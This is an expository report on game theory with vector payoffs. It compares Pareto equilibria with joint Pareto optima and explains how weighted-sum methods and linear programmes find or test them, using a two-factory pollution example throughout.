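# Nash equilibria and Pareto optimality in multi-criteria games

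## Games with several criteria, and two meanings of "Pareto optimal"

Game theory studies decisions whose results also depend on what other people decide. A game has players, a set of strategies for each player, and a payoff to each player for every combination of strategies. In the textbook case, a payoff is a single number, such as a sum of money. The usual solution is then a Nash equilibrium, a combination of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. In a multi-criteria game, each player cares about several quantities, so their payoff is a list of numbers. Some authors call these multi-objective games or games with vector payoffs.

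Two lists of payoffs, unlike two numbers, cannot always be ranked, so we need a test such as Pareto optimality to compare them. The Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto (1848–1923) applied the idea to whole economies. A state of affairs is optimal in his sense if no available change would help someone without hurting someone else. The same test works for one person with several aims, whose choice is Pareto optimal if no other choice would serve one aim better without serving another worse. A multi-criteria game has several people and several aims, so "Pareto optimal" can refer to people or to aims, and an outcome can be optimal in one sense but not the other. Much of the confusion about how equilibria relate to Pareto optima comes from mixing up these two meanings.

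Zhao (1991), in *The Equilibria of a Multiple Objective Game*, describes multi-criteria games as involving two kinds of conflict. Players are in conflict with one another, as in ordinary game theory, and each player also faces conflict among their own objectives, as in multi-objective optimisation.

A player sometimes cannot add up his criteria because nobody knows the rate of exchange between them. Shapley and Rigby (1959), in *Equilibrium points in games with vector payoffs*, describe an operations research group that had to analyse a combat situation in which one side moved its forces and the other tried to delay them. Each pair of strategies produced both a delay and some losses. Both would matter in the battle to follow, so some exchange ratio had to exist, but every effort to estimate it failed. The group fell back on several rather arbitrary weightings and brought the problem to the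 mathematician Lloyd Shapley. Shapley (1956), in *Equilibrium Points in Games with Vector Payoffs*, accordingly starts from payoffs that list men, ships or money whose relative values are unknown.

### Two factories

A small example will serve from here on. Factories A and B stand side by side. Each can run clean or dirty, and each cares about its profit and the quality of its own air. Factory A runs dirty with probability p, and B with probability q. Their payoffs are:

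- A's profit is 3 + p − s q, and A's air quality is 4 − p − s q.
- B's profit is 3 + q − s p, and B's air quality is 4 − q − s p.

Running dirty adds one unit to a factory's own profit and takes one unit off its own air. It also takes s units off each of the neighbour's criteria, so s measures the harm done next door. With s = 2 the four combinations of clean and dirty give these lists, profit first:

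| s = 2 | B clean | B dirty |
|---|---|---|
| **A clean** | A (3, 4), B (3, 4) | A (1, 2), B (4, 3) |
| **A dirty** | A (4, 3), B (1, 2) | A (2, 1), B (2, 1) |

If the harm to the neighbour is milder, at s = 1/2, the formulas give:

| s = 1/2 | B clean | B dirty |
|---|---|---|
| **A clean** | A (3, 4), B (3, 4) | A (2.5, 3.5), B (4, 3) |
| **A dirty** | A (4, 3), B (2.5, 3.5) | A (3.5, 2.5), B (3.5, 2.5) |

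In the last version the smoke blows away from the factory that makes it and lands only on the neighbour. Profits are as they were at s = 2, but A's air quality is now 4 − 2q and B's is 4 − 2p:

| Smoke blows away | B clean | B dirty |
|---|---|---|
| **A clean** | A (3, 4), B (3, 4) | A (1, 2), B (4, 4) |
| **A dirty** | A (4, 4), B (1, 2) | A (2, 2), B (2, 2) |

The equilibria and the Pareto optima will relate to each other differently in the three versions.

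Players maximise their payoffs throughout this report. Some authors write the same games with costs, which players minimise, and I flag their results wherever they come up. Negating every entry converts between the two conventions.

### Profiles, mixed strategies and the comparison of lists

A profile consists of one strategy for each player, such as "A dirty, B clean" or the pair p = 0.3, q = 0.8. In a general game, x denotes a profile, xᵢ is player i's strategy in it, and x₋ᵢ is the strategies of everyone else. Player i's payoff list is uᵢ(x). Players may have different criteria, and different numbers of them.

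A pure strategy is a definite choice, such as running dirty. A mixed strategy assigns a probability to each pure strategy, and the players draw independently. The payoff list of a mixed profile is the average of the lists in the table, weighted by each cell's probability. At s = 2 with p = q = 1/2, each cell has probability 1/4, and A's expected profit is (3 + 1 + 4 + 2)/4 = 2.5. The formula also gives 3 + 0.5 − 1 = 2.5. Shapley states the underlying assumption that players treat a lottery over lists as equivalent to its average list.

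Some strategy profiles may be unavailable. Feinstein and Rudloff (2021), in *Characterizing and Computing the Set of Nash Equilibria via Vector Optimization*, describe a game by a set of feasible profiles. With two players and two strategies each, this set has four points if only pure strategies count and is a square if the players may mix. A cap on the two factories' combined smoke would remove part of that square.

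Somasundaram and Baras (2009), in *Pareto Nash Replies for Multi-Objective Games*, distinguish three ways in which one list can be at least as good as another. A list weakly dominates another if it is at least as good in every entry. It dominates, or Pareto dominates, the other if it is also better in at least one entry. It strictly dominates the other if it is better in every entry. So (4, 3) strictly dominates (2, 1), while (4, 4) dominates (3, 4) but not strictly, because the second entries tie. Neither of (3, 4) and (4, 3) dominates the other, so we can't rank them without a rate of exchange between profit and air.

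Some authors use a more general way to compare lists, called an ordering cone. The cone is a set of differences, and list b is at least as good as list a when b − a lies in it. For the ordinary Pareto comparison, the cone contains every list without a negative entry. If factory A would always give up one unit of air for two units of profit, we add the difference (2, −1) and everything that follows from it, and some lists that were incomparable can now be ranked. Dominance means the ordinary kind unless a cone is explicitly mentioned.

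### Pareto comparison inside one player's list

When each player's payoff is a single number, x is a Nash equilibrium if no player i has a strategy yᵢ for which uᵢ(yᵢ, x₋ᵢ) is larger than uᵢ(x). When payoffs are lists, the natural replacement for "larger than" is dominance. A profile x is a Pareto equilibrium if no player i has a strategy yᵢ for which uᵢ(yᵢ, x₋ᵢ) dominates uᵢ(x), so a player who changes strategy alone cannot improve one of his criteria without worsening another.

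Under this definition, only one player moves at a time while the others stay where they are, and only that player's criteria are compared, so harm to the neighbour doesn't count.

Lin, He and colleagues (2025), in *Game-Theoretic Understandings of Multi-Agent Systems with Multiple Objectives*, point out that a Pareto equilibrium is a Pareto optimal choice when there is only one player, and a Nash equilibrium when each player has only one criterion. They also explain why the players' efficient choices cannot be worked out separately and then combined. Their example is a pair of traffic signals at neighbouring intersections, each weighing throughput against fairness among its queues. Cars that leave one intersection join the queues at the other, so whether a controller can raise throughput without losing fairness depends on the neighbour's signal plan. The factories are simpler in this respect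 because B's smoke shifts all of A's lists by the same amount and so never changes which of them dominate which.

In a weak Pareto equilibrium, no player can reach a list of payoffs that is better than his present one on every criterion. Every Pareto equilibrium is also a weak one, but the converse fails. Lin and colleagues give an example with one player and two actions, worth (0, 0) and (1, 0). The first action is a weak Pareto equilibrium because the second does not improve the second criterion, but it is not a Pareto equilibrium because (1, 0) dominates (0, 0). Shapley defined both concepts in 1956, calling them strong and weak equilibrium points.

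An ideal equilibrium is far more demanding. As Deepan, Kumam and Chaipunya (2026) define it in *Stability of ideal Nash equilibrium points in generalized multi-criteria games, interval-valued games*, each player's list must be at least as good in every criterion as any list he could reach by changing only his own strategy. A player whose criteria conflict usually has no strategy that achieves this. If he does have one, his undominated strategies under the ordinary Pareto comparison are exactly his ideal ones.

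In games with several criteria, allowing mixed strategies can eliminate a pure equilibrium. Ismaili (2018), in *On Existence, Mixtures, Computation and Efficiency in Multi-objective Games*, gives the example of a single player with three actions worth (1, 4), (2, 2) and (4, 1). No action dominates another, so all three are equilibria if the player must choose a pure strategy. But mixing the first and third actions with equal probability gives an expected payoff of (2.5, 2.5), which is better than (2, 2) on both criteria, so the second action is no longer an equilibrium. This cannot happen with one criterion, because an average of numbers never exceeds the largest of them.

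Ismaili regards this as a defect and proposes to accept any mixture of pure strategies that no other pure strategy dominates. This allows (2, 2) again, which a cautious player might well prefer to a gamble between extremes. But it also accepts strategies whose expected list is dominated by that of another strategy. This report uses the usual definition, which goes back to Shapley and David Blackwell and compares expected lists.

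Pareto equilibrium is a permissive concept. A player who does not rank the criteria against each other has fewer reasons to change strategy, so more profiles are stable. In a toy example of Ismaili's, five shops each choose between two activities and care about both sales revenue and the natural resources that remain. With random integers as payoffs, 13 of the 32 pure profiles are equilibria. Ismaili also considers random games with n players in which each player has β undominated replies to every combination of the others' strategies. The average number of pure equilibria is then βⁿ. With five players and β = 2, the average is 32, and the actual number lies between 16 and 48 with probability at least 7/8.

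### Pareto comparison across all players

The other use of Pareto's idea puts all the players' criteria into one list. With three players and two criteria each, the list has six entries. In *A survey of solution concepts in multicriteria games*, Anand, Shashishekhar and colleagues (1995) call the set of such lists the full payoff space. They note that this approach treats the game as the problem of a single decision maker who has all the players' criteria. It suits players who cooperate and respect one another's aims.

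A feasible profile x is a joint Pareto optimum if no other feasible profile y gives a full list of payoffs (u₁(y), …, uₙ(y)) that dominates (u₁(x), …, uₙ(x)). All players may change strategies at once in moving from x to y, but y does not dominate x if any player does worse in any criterion.

When both factories run dirty at s = 2, each gets the list (2, 1). To check whether this profile is a Pareto equilibrium, we hold B dirty and compare A's list with those A could get by changing only its own strategy, which run from (2, 1) to (1, 2) as A cleans up. We then do the same for B. To check whether the profile is a joint optimum, we compare all four numbers, (2, 1, 2, 1), with those of every other profile, including (3, 4, 3, 4).

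The test for a joint optimum allows more alternatives than the test for an equilibrium, because all players can move at once, and this makes it harder for a profile to remain undominated. It also counts every player's criteria, which makes it easier, because an alternative dominates only if it hurts no one. So an equilibrium need not be a joint optimum, since the players might all do better by moving together, and a joint optimum need not be an equilibrium, since one player might gain at another's expense.

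This does not require several criteria. *A comparison of the notions of optimality in soft constraints* (2008) describes a prisoner's dilemma in which each player chooses C or N and receives a single number as his payoff. The only Nash equilibrium is for both to choose N, which is also the only one of the four outcomes that is not Pareto efficient. For example, the payoffs could be 2 each if both choose C, 1 each if both choose N, and otherwise 3 for the player who chose N and 0 for the other.

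Feinstein and Rudloff, whose players minimise costs, warn that minimising all the players' costs jointly generally does not produce a Nash equilibrium. Each player's own problem holds the others' strategies fixed, whereas the joint problem lets all the strategies vary.

Zhao's definition covers both meanings. For a group S of players, it holds the strategies of everyone outside S fixed and puts the criteria of all members of S into one list. A profile is S-efficient if the group cannot reach a list of values that dominates the current one. A profile that is S-efficient for each single player is a Pareto equilibrium. When S contains all the players, the S-efficient profiles are the joint Pareto optima. A claim that a profile is "Pareto optimal" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which group is free to change its strategies.

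### The same words for different things

The literature has several names for the same concept. Deepan and colleagues call Shapley's strong equilibrium point an efficient Nash equilibrium, and Lin and colleagues call it a Pareto-Nash equilibrium. All of these are Pareto equilibria in the sense above. According to *Distribution-Valued Games* (2021), the word "Pareto" became attached to Shapley's concept only later.

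Zhao uses the term "Nash equilibrium" for a slightly stronger condition, in which each player's choice must be properly efficient. This means that the choice is undominated and that there is a limit on how much of one criterion the player could gain per unit lost in some other. The extra requirement makes no difference in games with finitely many pure strategies where players can mix.

"Pareto equilibrium" has a different meaning in *Dynamic Set Values for Nonzero Sum Games with Multiple Equilibriums* (2020), where players minimise costs. There it is a Nash equilibrium that no other Nash equilibrium improves on, even if all the players could do better at a profile that is not an equilibrium. The paper uses "strong Pareto equilibrium" for a Nash equilibrium that no profile of any kind improves on. *The Complexity of Computational Problems about Nash Equilibria in Symmetric Win-Lose Games*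 (2019) calls this a "Pareto-Optimal" Nash equilibrium, defined as a Nash equilibrium that is also a joint Pareto optimum among all mixed profiles.

Ismaili uses a different test from joint Pareto optimality. It adds up the players' payoffs separately for each criterion, with all the revenue in one total and all the remaining resources in another, and calls an outcome efficient if no other outcome's totals dominate its own. Any profile that is efficient in this sense is a joint Pareto optimum, but the converse fails. In the prisoner's dilemma above, the outcome with payoffs 3 and 0 is a joint optimum because every alternative leaves the first player with less. But its total is 3, and the total is 4 when both players choose C, so it is inefficient by Ismaili's standard.

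## Finding the equilibria by weighting the criteria

If a player knew how much weight he gave each criterion, he could combine his payoffs into a weighted sum and play an ordinary game. The usual way to find Pareto equilibria is to assume weights for each player, solve the resulting ordinary game, and repeat with other weights.

For each player i we choose positive weights wᵢ₁, …, wᵢₘ, one for each of his criteria, that add up to 1. His payoff in the weighted game is the single number

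vᵢ(x) = wᵢ₁uᵢ₁(x) + … + wᵢₘuᵢₘ(x),

where uᵢₖ(x) is his payoff in criterion k. We find the Nash equilibria of the weighted game by any method for ordinary games, then change the weights and start again. Making the weights add up to 1 costs nothing, because multiplying all of a player's payoffs by the same positive number leaves his best responses as they were. Each player has his own weights, which need not match anyone else's.

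When players can mix over finitely many pure strategies, a strategy profile is a Pareto equilibrium of the original game exactly when it is a Nash equilibrium of the weighted game for some choice of positive weights.

### The factories with weights

Let factory A put weight w on profit and 1 − w on air. In the first two versions of the game, its weighted payoff is

w(3 + p − sq) + (1 − w)(4 − p − sq) = 4 − w + (2w − 1)p − sq.

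Factory A controls only p, so the last term has no effect on its choice. A runs clean if w is below 1/2 and dirty if w is above 1/2. If w is exactly 1/2, every p is equally good. Factory B decides the same way, and the harm s does not affect either decision.

Suppose A's weight on profit is 0.3 and B's is 0.6. In the only Nash equilibrium, A runs clean and B runs dirty. At s = 2, A gets (1, 2), which is worth 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 2 = 1.7. Running dirty would give it (2, 1), which is worth 1.3.

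When both weights are 1/2, each factory is indifferent between its strategies, so every profile is a Nash equilibrium of the weighted game. Every profile, pure or mixed, is therefore a Pareto equilibrium, both at s = 2 and at s = 1/2. We can also see this without weights, because a factory that changes its strategy alone gains in one criterion, profit or air quality, exactly what it loses in the other, so its new payoff list never dominates the old one.

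When the smoke blows away, A's weighted payoff becomes 4 − w + wp − 2q. This rises with p for every positive w, so A always runs dirty, and so does B. "Both dirty" is the only Pareto equilibrium. Each factory gets (2, 2) there, although each would get (3, 4) if both ran clean.

### Shapley's theorem

Shapley proved the result in 1956 for two-person zero-sum games in which each entry of the payoff matrix A is a list of numbers. One player picks a row and wants every number in the list to be large, and the other picks a column and wants every number to be small. In the combat problem that motivated the paper, the numbers measured delay and losses. If the players choose rows and columns with probabilities x and y, the average outcome is the list xAy.

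His strong and weak equilibrium points are the Pareto and weak Pareto equilibria of this game. The theorem then reads:

- The strong equilibrium points are exactly the Nash equilibria of the ordinary games in which the row player receives α·xAy and the column player receives −β·xAy, for some weight lists α and β whose entries are all positive.
- The weak equilibrium points are the Nash equilibria of the same games when α and β may contain zeros, as long as neither list consists only of zeros.

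If α = β, the weighted game is again zero-sum and fairly easy to solve. Shapley notes that this finds some of the equilibria, but finding all of them requires different weights for the two players. The weighted game is then no longer zero-sum, even though the players' interests conflict on every component. For example, if the moving side cares mostly about delay and the blocking side mostly about losses, both may prefer a quick move with heavy losses to a slow one with light losses.

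Shapley adds that the theorem also holds when the game is not zero-sum, and that the two players need not have the same criteria. He finds the arguments for a non-cooperative solution less compelling in that case, presumably because players whose interests partly agree can gain from a deal.

The operations research group that had failed to estimate an exchange ratio could have used this theorem. According to Shapley and Rigby, it would at least have sharpened the group's questions about the ratio, and it would probably have eliminated many pairs of strategies as unsuitable or as suited only to extreme weightings. They also explain that with K + 1 criteria, each player has K free weights, so the equilibria form a family with 2K parameters, where a comparable numerical game has a single solution. For delay and losses, K is 1 and the family has two parameters.

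### Why the method works

One direction of the proof requires only that the weights be positive, and it holds in any game, whatever its strategy sets. Let x be a Nash equilibrium of a weighted game with positive weights, and suppose some player could change his own strategy so that none of his criteria got worse and at least one improved. Because the weights are positive, his weighted payoff would rise, which contradicts x being a Nash equilibrium. So x is a Pareto equilibrium.

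The converse is harder because we have to find the weights. We start from a Pareto equilibrium and fix the strategies of all players but one. Each of this player's pure strategies gives him one list, and mixing gives him weighted averages of those lists. The lists he can reach therefore form a polytope, a flat-sided shape with finitely many corners, such as a segment, triangle or pyramid. We call its corners c₁, …, c_L and his current list v\*. Since he is at a Pareto equilibrium, no list in the polytope dominates v\*.

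Lin and colleagues give a short proof that such a point always has positive supporting weights, meaning weights under which no point of the polytope scores higher. Let dₗ = cₗ − v\* for each corner cₗ. Suppose that some combination of these differences with non-negative coefficients had no negative entry and at least one positive entry. Dividing it by the sum of the coefficients would give the difference between an average of the corners and v\*, and that average would dominate v\*. So no such combination exists. By Farkas' lemma, a standard result on linear inequalities, there is then a list λ whose entries are all at least 1 and for which λ·dₗ ≤ 0 for every corner. Dividing λ by the sum of its entries gives the weights. No corner scores higher than v\* under them, so no average of corners does either.

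We repeat this for every player. Each player's strategy is then a best response under their own weights, so the profile is a Nash equilibrium of the weighted game.

For example, a player might have three actions worth (0, 4), (3, 3) and (4, 0) against his opponents' current strategies. Subtracting the middle action's values from those of the other two gives (−3, 1) and (1, −3). The middle action is therefore a best response when λ₂ ≤ 3λ₁ and λ₁ ≤ 3λ₂, which means the weight on the first criterion is between 1/4 and 3/4. At 1/4, the first two actions tie at 3, so every mixture of them is also a best response. At 3/4, the same is true of the last two.

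Two weightings are therefore enough to find all of this player's undominated replies. Somasundaram and Baras show that, when the opponents' strategies are fixed, some finite set of weights always yields every undominated reply, because a polytope has finitely many faces.

### Zero weights, convexity and existence

Weak Pareto equilibria correspond to non-negative weights, some but not all of which may be zero. If a player could improve all his criteria at once, his weighted sum would increase under any such weights, so a Nash equilibrium of the weighted game is a weak Pareto equilibrium.

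For the converse, let v\* be a player's list at a weak Pareto equilibrium. The lists that beat v\* in every entry form a convex set, meaning one that contains every average of its members. The lists he can reach form another convex set, and the two do not overlap. A flat surface therefore separates them, and the direction perpendicular to it gives the weights. No weight can be negative, because the set of better lists extends without limit in every positive direction, but some can be zero.

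The third version of the factories shows the difference this makes. With w = 0, A cares only about air, which its own smoke no longer affects, so every p is a best response. Every profile is then a weak Pareto equilibrium, while "both dirty" remains the only Pareto equilibrium. This game is one of the exceptions Shapley and Rigby allow for when they remark that the strong equilibria usually differ from the weak ones only at the boundary of the set.

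Lin and colleagues point out that a weak equilibrium that is not a Pareto equilibrium can only come from a weighted game with at least one zero weight. Drawing the weights at random from a continuous distribution therefore yields, with probability one, only Pareto equilibria.

The converse depends on convexity. If the players cannot mix, a Pareto equilibrium may not be an equilibrium under any weights. In Ismaili's example, a single player has actions worth (1, 4), (2, 2) and (4, 1), all of which are Pareto equilibria in pure strategies. With weight w on the first criterion and 1 − w on the second, the second action is a best response only if 4 − 3w ≤ 2 and 1 + 3w ≤ 2, which is impossible because w would have to be at least 2/3 and at most 1/3. *Existence of equilibrium for multiobjective games in abstract convex spaces* (2013) notes that, in general, a Pareto equilibrium need not be an equilibrium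 of a weighted game.

To guarantee positive weights, the set must have flat sides as well as being convex. In a round disk of radius 1 centred on (0, 0), nothing dominates the point (1, 0). But with any positive weight on the second criterion, a point slightly further up the rim scores higher, so only the weights 1 and 0 support (1, 0). Shapley made the same observation about a sphere in 1956 and concluded that strong equilibria are harder to characterise when players have infinitely many strategies. The result for weak equilibria carries over to that case unchanged.

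For any positive weights, the weighted game has an equilibrium in mixed strategies by Nash's theorem, and this is a Pareto equilibrium. So every finite game with several criteria has at least one. A direct proof would be harder. Somasundaram and Baras point out that Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, a usual tool for such proofs, does not apply, because a player's undominated replies need not form a convex set. In the example with (0, 4), (3, 3) and (4, 0), the first and third actions are undominated, but mixing them equally gives (2, 2), which is worse than (3, 3) in both criteria. Fixing the weights avoids this problem because each player then maximizes a single number, so the best responses form a convex set.

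If we know something about the exchange rate, we have fewer weights to try. When an ordering cone replaces the ordinary Pareto comparison, the admissible weights are those that give every difference in the cone a non-negative total. *Online Scalarization in Vector-Valued Games* (2026) states the correspondence for weak equilibria in this general form. Suppose we know that both factories would give up one unit of air for half a unit of profit. The weights must then satisfy w/2 − (1 − w) ≥ 0, so w is at least 2/3, and both factories run dirty in all three versions. To reach this conclusion, we only need to know which side of one-for-one the exchange rate falls on.

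### Players who cannot rank every outcome

Bade (2005), in *Nash equilibrium in games with incomplete preferences*, reaches the same method from economics. Her players have incomplete preferences, so they cannot compare some pairs of outcomes. She shows that the set of Nash equilibria of such a game is the union of the sets of Nash equilibria of certain games in which the players can compare all outcomes. If a list of concave functions represents the preferences, a simple linear procedure produces these games. Concavity serves the same purpose as mixing in a matrix game, because it makes the average of two strategies at least as good, in every criterion, as the average of their results.

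Her examples are firms that want both profit and sales. In a small example of our own, two firms produce quantities q₁ and q₂ of the same good at a cost of 3 per unit, and the price is 12 − q₁ − q₂. If firm i puts weight wᵢ on profit and the rest on sales revenue, its weighted payoff is its revenue minus 3wᵢqᵢ, so it behaves like a profit maximiser with a unit cost of 3wᵢ. In equilibrium firm 1 produces 4 − 2w₁ + w₂, and firm 2 produces 4 − 2w₂ + w₁. Two firms that care only about profit produce 3 each, and two that care only about revenue produce 4 each. If one firm maximises profit and the other revenue, the first produces 2 and the second 5.

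The ordinary outcome, with 3 units each, is also a Pareto equilibrium, because any change in a firm's output would lower its profit. But as with the rim of the disk, no positive weights give this outcome. At the profit-maximising quantity, producing slightly more barely lowers profit but noticeably raises revenue, so any positive weight on revenue leads the firm to produce more.

### Games played over time

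Lin and colleagues extend the equivalence to finite Markov games. These games last a fixed number of steps, and at each step the game is in one of finitely many states, such as the lengths of the queues at two intersections. All players act at once, and their joint action determines each player's list of rewards and the probabilities of the next state. A policy gives the probability of each action at every step and state, and a player's payoff is the expected sum of his reward lists. Lin and colleagues prove that, as in matrix games, the Pareto equilibria are exactly the Nash equilibria of the weighted games with positive weights.

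The easy half of the proof needs no change. Each weighted game has an equilibrium, which can be found by working backwards. At the last step, every state is an ordinary finite game, so it has an equilibrium by Nash's theorem. The values of that equilibrium then enter the payoffs of the step before, and the same argument applies at each earlier step.

The other half is harder because a payoff is no longer an average weighted by the probabilities that a player chooses. Suppose a player invests at step 1 with probability a. If he has invested, he harvests a reward of 1 at step 2 with probability b; otherwise he gets nothing. His expected reward is ab. The policies (0, 0) and (1, 1) are worth 0 and 1, but the policy halfway between them is worth 1/4, not 1/2. So the argument that the reachable lists are averages of finitely many corners fails.

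Lin and colleagues repair it by describing a policy differently. With the opponents' policies fixed, they record for each step, state and action the probability that the player is in that state at that step and takes that action. This record is the policy's occupancy measure. It must satisfy only finitely many linear conditions:

- No probability is negative.
- At the first step, all the probability lies on the starting state.
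- At every later step, the total probability of a state equals the probability that flows into it from the step before.

The occupancy measures therefore form a polytope. Every point in it comes from some policy, which we recover by dividing the probability of each state and action by the total probability of that state. The player's expected list is the sum of the reward lists, each multiplied by the probability of receiving it, so it is linear in the occupancy measure. In the small example, ab is one of the recorded probabilities. A linear map turns a polytope into a polytope, so the set of lists the player can reach has flat sides after all, and the lemma on positive weights applies as before.

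The same description gives a test for a particular profile that doesn't require guessing weights. For each player, the test maximises the sum of the gains over all his criteria, subject to no criterion getting worse. This is a linear programme, which standard software solves quickly. The profile is a Pareto equilibrium exactly when the maximum is zero for every player.

### Ideal equilibria

Under the method of weights, a profile is a Pareto equilibrium if it is an equilibrium for at least one choice of positive weights, so the Pareto equilibria are the union of the equilibrium sets for all such weights. The intersection of these sets gives the ideal equilibria, which remain equilibria whatever the weights are. Voorneveld, Grahn and Dufwenberg (2000) proposed the concept in *Ideal equilibria in noncooperative multicriteria games* because an analyst usually doesn't know the weights.

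The intersection is much easier to compute than the union. A strategy that is best on each criterion separately is best under any weighting, so we only need to check the weightings that put all the weight on one criterion. Voorneveld and colleagues show that the number of weighted games needed is at most the largest number of criteria any player has. For the factories this means two games, one in which both care only about profit and one in which both care only about air.

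At s = 2 and s = 1/2, the only equilibrium of the profit game is "both dirty" and the only equilibrium of the air game is "both clean". The two games share no equilibrium, so there is no ideal equilibrium. When the smoke blows away, "both dirty" is still the only equilibrium of the profit game, but every profile is an equilibrium of the air game, so "both dirty" is ideal.

Deepan and colleagues give an even smaller game without an ideal equilibrium, in which one player picks t between 0 and 1 and receives (t, 1 − t). *A note on ideal Nash equilibrium in multicriteria games* (2008) proves that ideal equilibria exist in some cases by combining the characterisation of Voorneveld and colleagues with a theorem on maximal elements.

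Deepan and colleagues study what happens to ideal equilibria when the game changes slightly. They measure the distance between two games by the largest differences in payoffs and in the sets of available strategies. If a sequence of games, each with an ideal equilibrium, approaches a limiting game, and the equilibria approach a profile x, then x is an ideal equilibrium of the limiting game. In each game of the sequence, the difference between a player's equilibrium list and the list from any alternative strategy lies in that player's ordering cone. The payoffs converge and the cone is closed, so the same holds in the limit. The theorem requires compact strategy sets and continuous payoffs, but the cones need not be convex. Weighting no longer characterises the ideal equilibria without convex cones, so this direct proof covers cases where weighting fails.

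This kind of stability does not guarantee that an ideal equilibrium survives a small change to the game. Suppose a little smoke leaks back in the third version, so that A's air quality is 4 − δp − 2q for some small positive δ, and likewise for B. Running dirty now worsens a factory's own air, so the game no longer has an ideal equilibrium, however small δ is. The theorem allows this because it compares only games that have an ideal equilibrium. Even among those games, the set of ideal equilibria can shrink suddenly. If a player with a single criterion picks x between 0 and 1 and receives zx, every x is an equilibrium at z = 0, but only x = 1 is one for any positive z. Deepan and colleagues show that such jumps are exceptional, in the sense that the set of ideal equilibria varies continuously at a dense set of the games that have one.

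### The cost of the method

There are infinitely many weights, and a grid can miss most of the equilibria. Suppose we try the ten values 0.05, 0.15, …, 0.95 for each factory's weight on profit at s = 2. Each of the 100 resulting weighted games has exactly one equilibrium, and together they give only the four pure profiles. Every mixed profile is also a Pareto equilibrium, but it appears only when some factory's weight is exactly 1/2. A finer grid can still miss that value, and random weights almost never equal it, so trying more weights need not help.

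In this example, one well-chosen pair of weights would have been enough. Borm, Vermeulen and Voorneveld (1998), in *The Structure of the Set of Equilibria for Two Person Multicriteria Games*, give an example where no finite number is. Player 1 chooses T, M or B, player 2 chooses L, C or R, and player 2 is indifferent between all outcomes. Player 1 has two criteria and receives these lists:

| | L | C | R |
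|---|---|---|---|
| **T** | (1, 1) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| **M** | (0, 0) | (4, 0) | (0, 0) |
| **B** | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 4) |

If player 2 plays L, C and R with probabilities l, c and r, the three rows give player 1 the payoffs (l, l), (4c, 0) and (0, 4r). Player 1 can mix all three rows in equilibrium only if (l, l) lies on the segment between the other two points, which requires lr + lc = 4cr, the equation of a curve. For a given weight w on the first criterion, the rows have equal weighted payoffs when l = 4wc = 4(1 − w)r. Only one point of the curve satisfies this, so each point needs its own weight. In an ordinary two-player game, by contrast, the equilibria form a finite union of polytopes, so a finite list of corners describes them completely. Borm and colleagues show that the same is true of two-player games with several criteria if one of the players has only two pure strategies.

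Their result doesn't conflict with that of Somasundaram and Baras, who hold the opponents' strategies fixed. Finitely many weights suffice against each mixed strategy of player 2, but the weights needed change with the strategy.

A weighted game can also have several equilibria, and a solver that stops at the first one will miss the others. Later sections describe methods that compute all the equilibria without weights.

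Even a complete search may find too many equilibria. In the factory example with s = 2, they fill the whole space of mixed strategies, although Shapley and Rigby hoped that equilibria would often fill only a small part of it and so limit the exchange ratios worth considering. *Distribution-Valued Games* contains plots of the equilibria of several small games, found by solving each game for many different weights, with 10,000 points per plot. In one of these games, every equilibrium uses at most two of the three strategies, while others show more complicated patterns.

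Bade finds the same multiplicity of equilibria in games with incomplete preferences. She suggests that keeping only those that pass some further test is less promising than one would hope. One such test is whether an equilibrium is perfect in Reinhard Selten's sense, meaning that it survives a small chance that players make mistakes. Borm, Tijs and van Megen (1999) show in *A perfectness concept for multicriteria games* that perfect equilibria exist in games with several criteria. They also give an example in which these do not correspond exactly to the perfect equilibria of the weighted games, so we cannot find them just by applying Selten's test to each weighted game.

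## Testing whether an equilibrium is a joint Pareto optimum

To show that a Pareto equilibrium is not a joint Pareto optimum, we only need to find one feasible profile whose full list dominates the equilibrium's. Proving that it is a joint Pareto optimum takes more work, because we have to rule out every alternative.

### Comparing lists in a small table

If the players have only a few pure strategies and can't mix them, we can compare the lists one by one. For the factories at s = 2, with A's criteria first, the full lists are:

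- (3, 4, 3, 4) if both are clean
- (1, 2, 4, 3) if only B is dirty
- (4, 3, 1, 2) if only A is dirty
- (2, 1, 2, 1) if both are dirty

The first list dominates the last, and no other pair is comparable. All four profiles are Pareto equilibria, but only three are joint optima among the pure profiles. At s = 1/2 the "both dirty" list becomes (3.5, 2.5, 3.5, 2.5). The list (3, 4, 3, 4) no longer dominates it, so all four profiles are joint optima among the pure profiles.

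A comparison of pure profiles can mislead us if the players are able to randomise. Gatti and Sandholm (2014), in *Finding the Pareto Curve in Bimatrix Games is Easy*, work through the following game, in which each player has a single payoff:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Row 1** | (2, 4) | (2.2, 2.6) |
| **Row 2** | (3, 1.3) | (4, 1) |

Player 1 does better in row 2 whatever player 2 does, and player 2 then prefers column 1, so the only Nash equilibrium has payoffs (3, 1.3). This equilibrium is not a joint Pareto optimum, even though every other cell gives one of the players less. If player 2 moves to column 2 and player 1 tosses a coin to choose the row, their average payoffs are (3.1, 1.8), which is better for both.

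### A linear programme for coordinated randomising

The test is easiest when the players can coordinate their randomising, for instance by tossing one coin that both of them see. They can then choose any lottery over the pure profiles. Let z_a be the probability of the pure profile a, and let d_ik be the improvement in player i's criterion k over the profile x that we want to test. We solve this problem:

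maximise the sum of all d_ik, subject to

Σ_a z_a u_ik(a) = u_ik(x) + d_ik for every player i and criterion k,

with Σ_a z_a = 1 and no z_a or d_ik negative.

This linear programme extends the earlier test for a Pareto equilibrium from one player's criteria to all players' criteria. If the maximum is zero, no lottery dominates x. If it is positive, the solution is a lottery that dominates x, and no other lottery dominates the solution, because any that did would have a larger total improvement.

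For "both dirty" at s = 2, the maximum is 8, reached by putting all the probability on "both clean". For the equilibrium with payoffs (3, 1.3) in the game above, the solution puts probability 1/2 on each of (2, 4) and (4, 1). This gives (3, 2.5), which raises player 2's payoff by 1.2 and leaves player 1's unchanged.

The programme has one unknown for each pure profile, so it grows quickly with the number of players. Two players with ten strategies each have 100 profiles, while twenty players with two strategies each have more than a million.

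When the maximum is zero, the Farkas' lemma argument used for a single player also gives positive weights, one for each criterion of each player, under which x has the highest weighted total of any profile. Unlike the weights that support an equilibrium, these weigh one player's criteria against another's.

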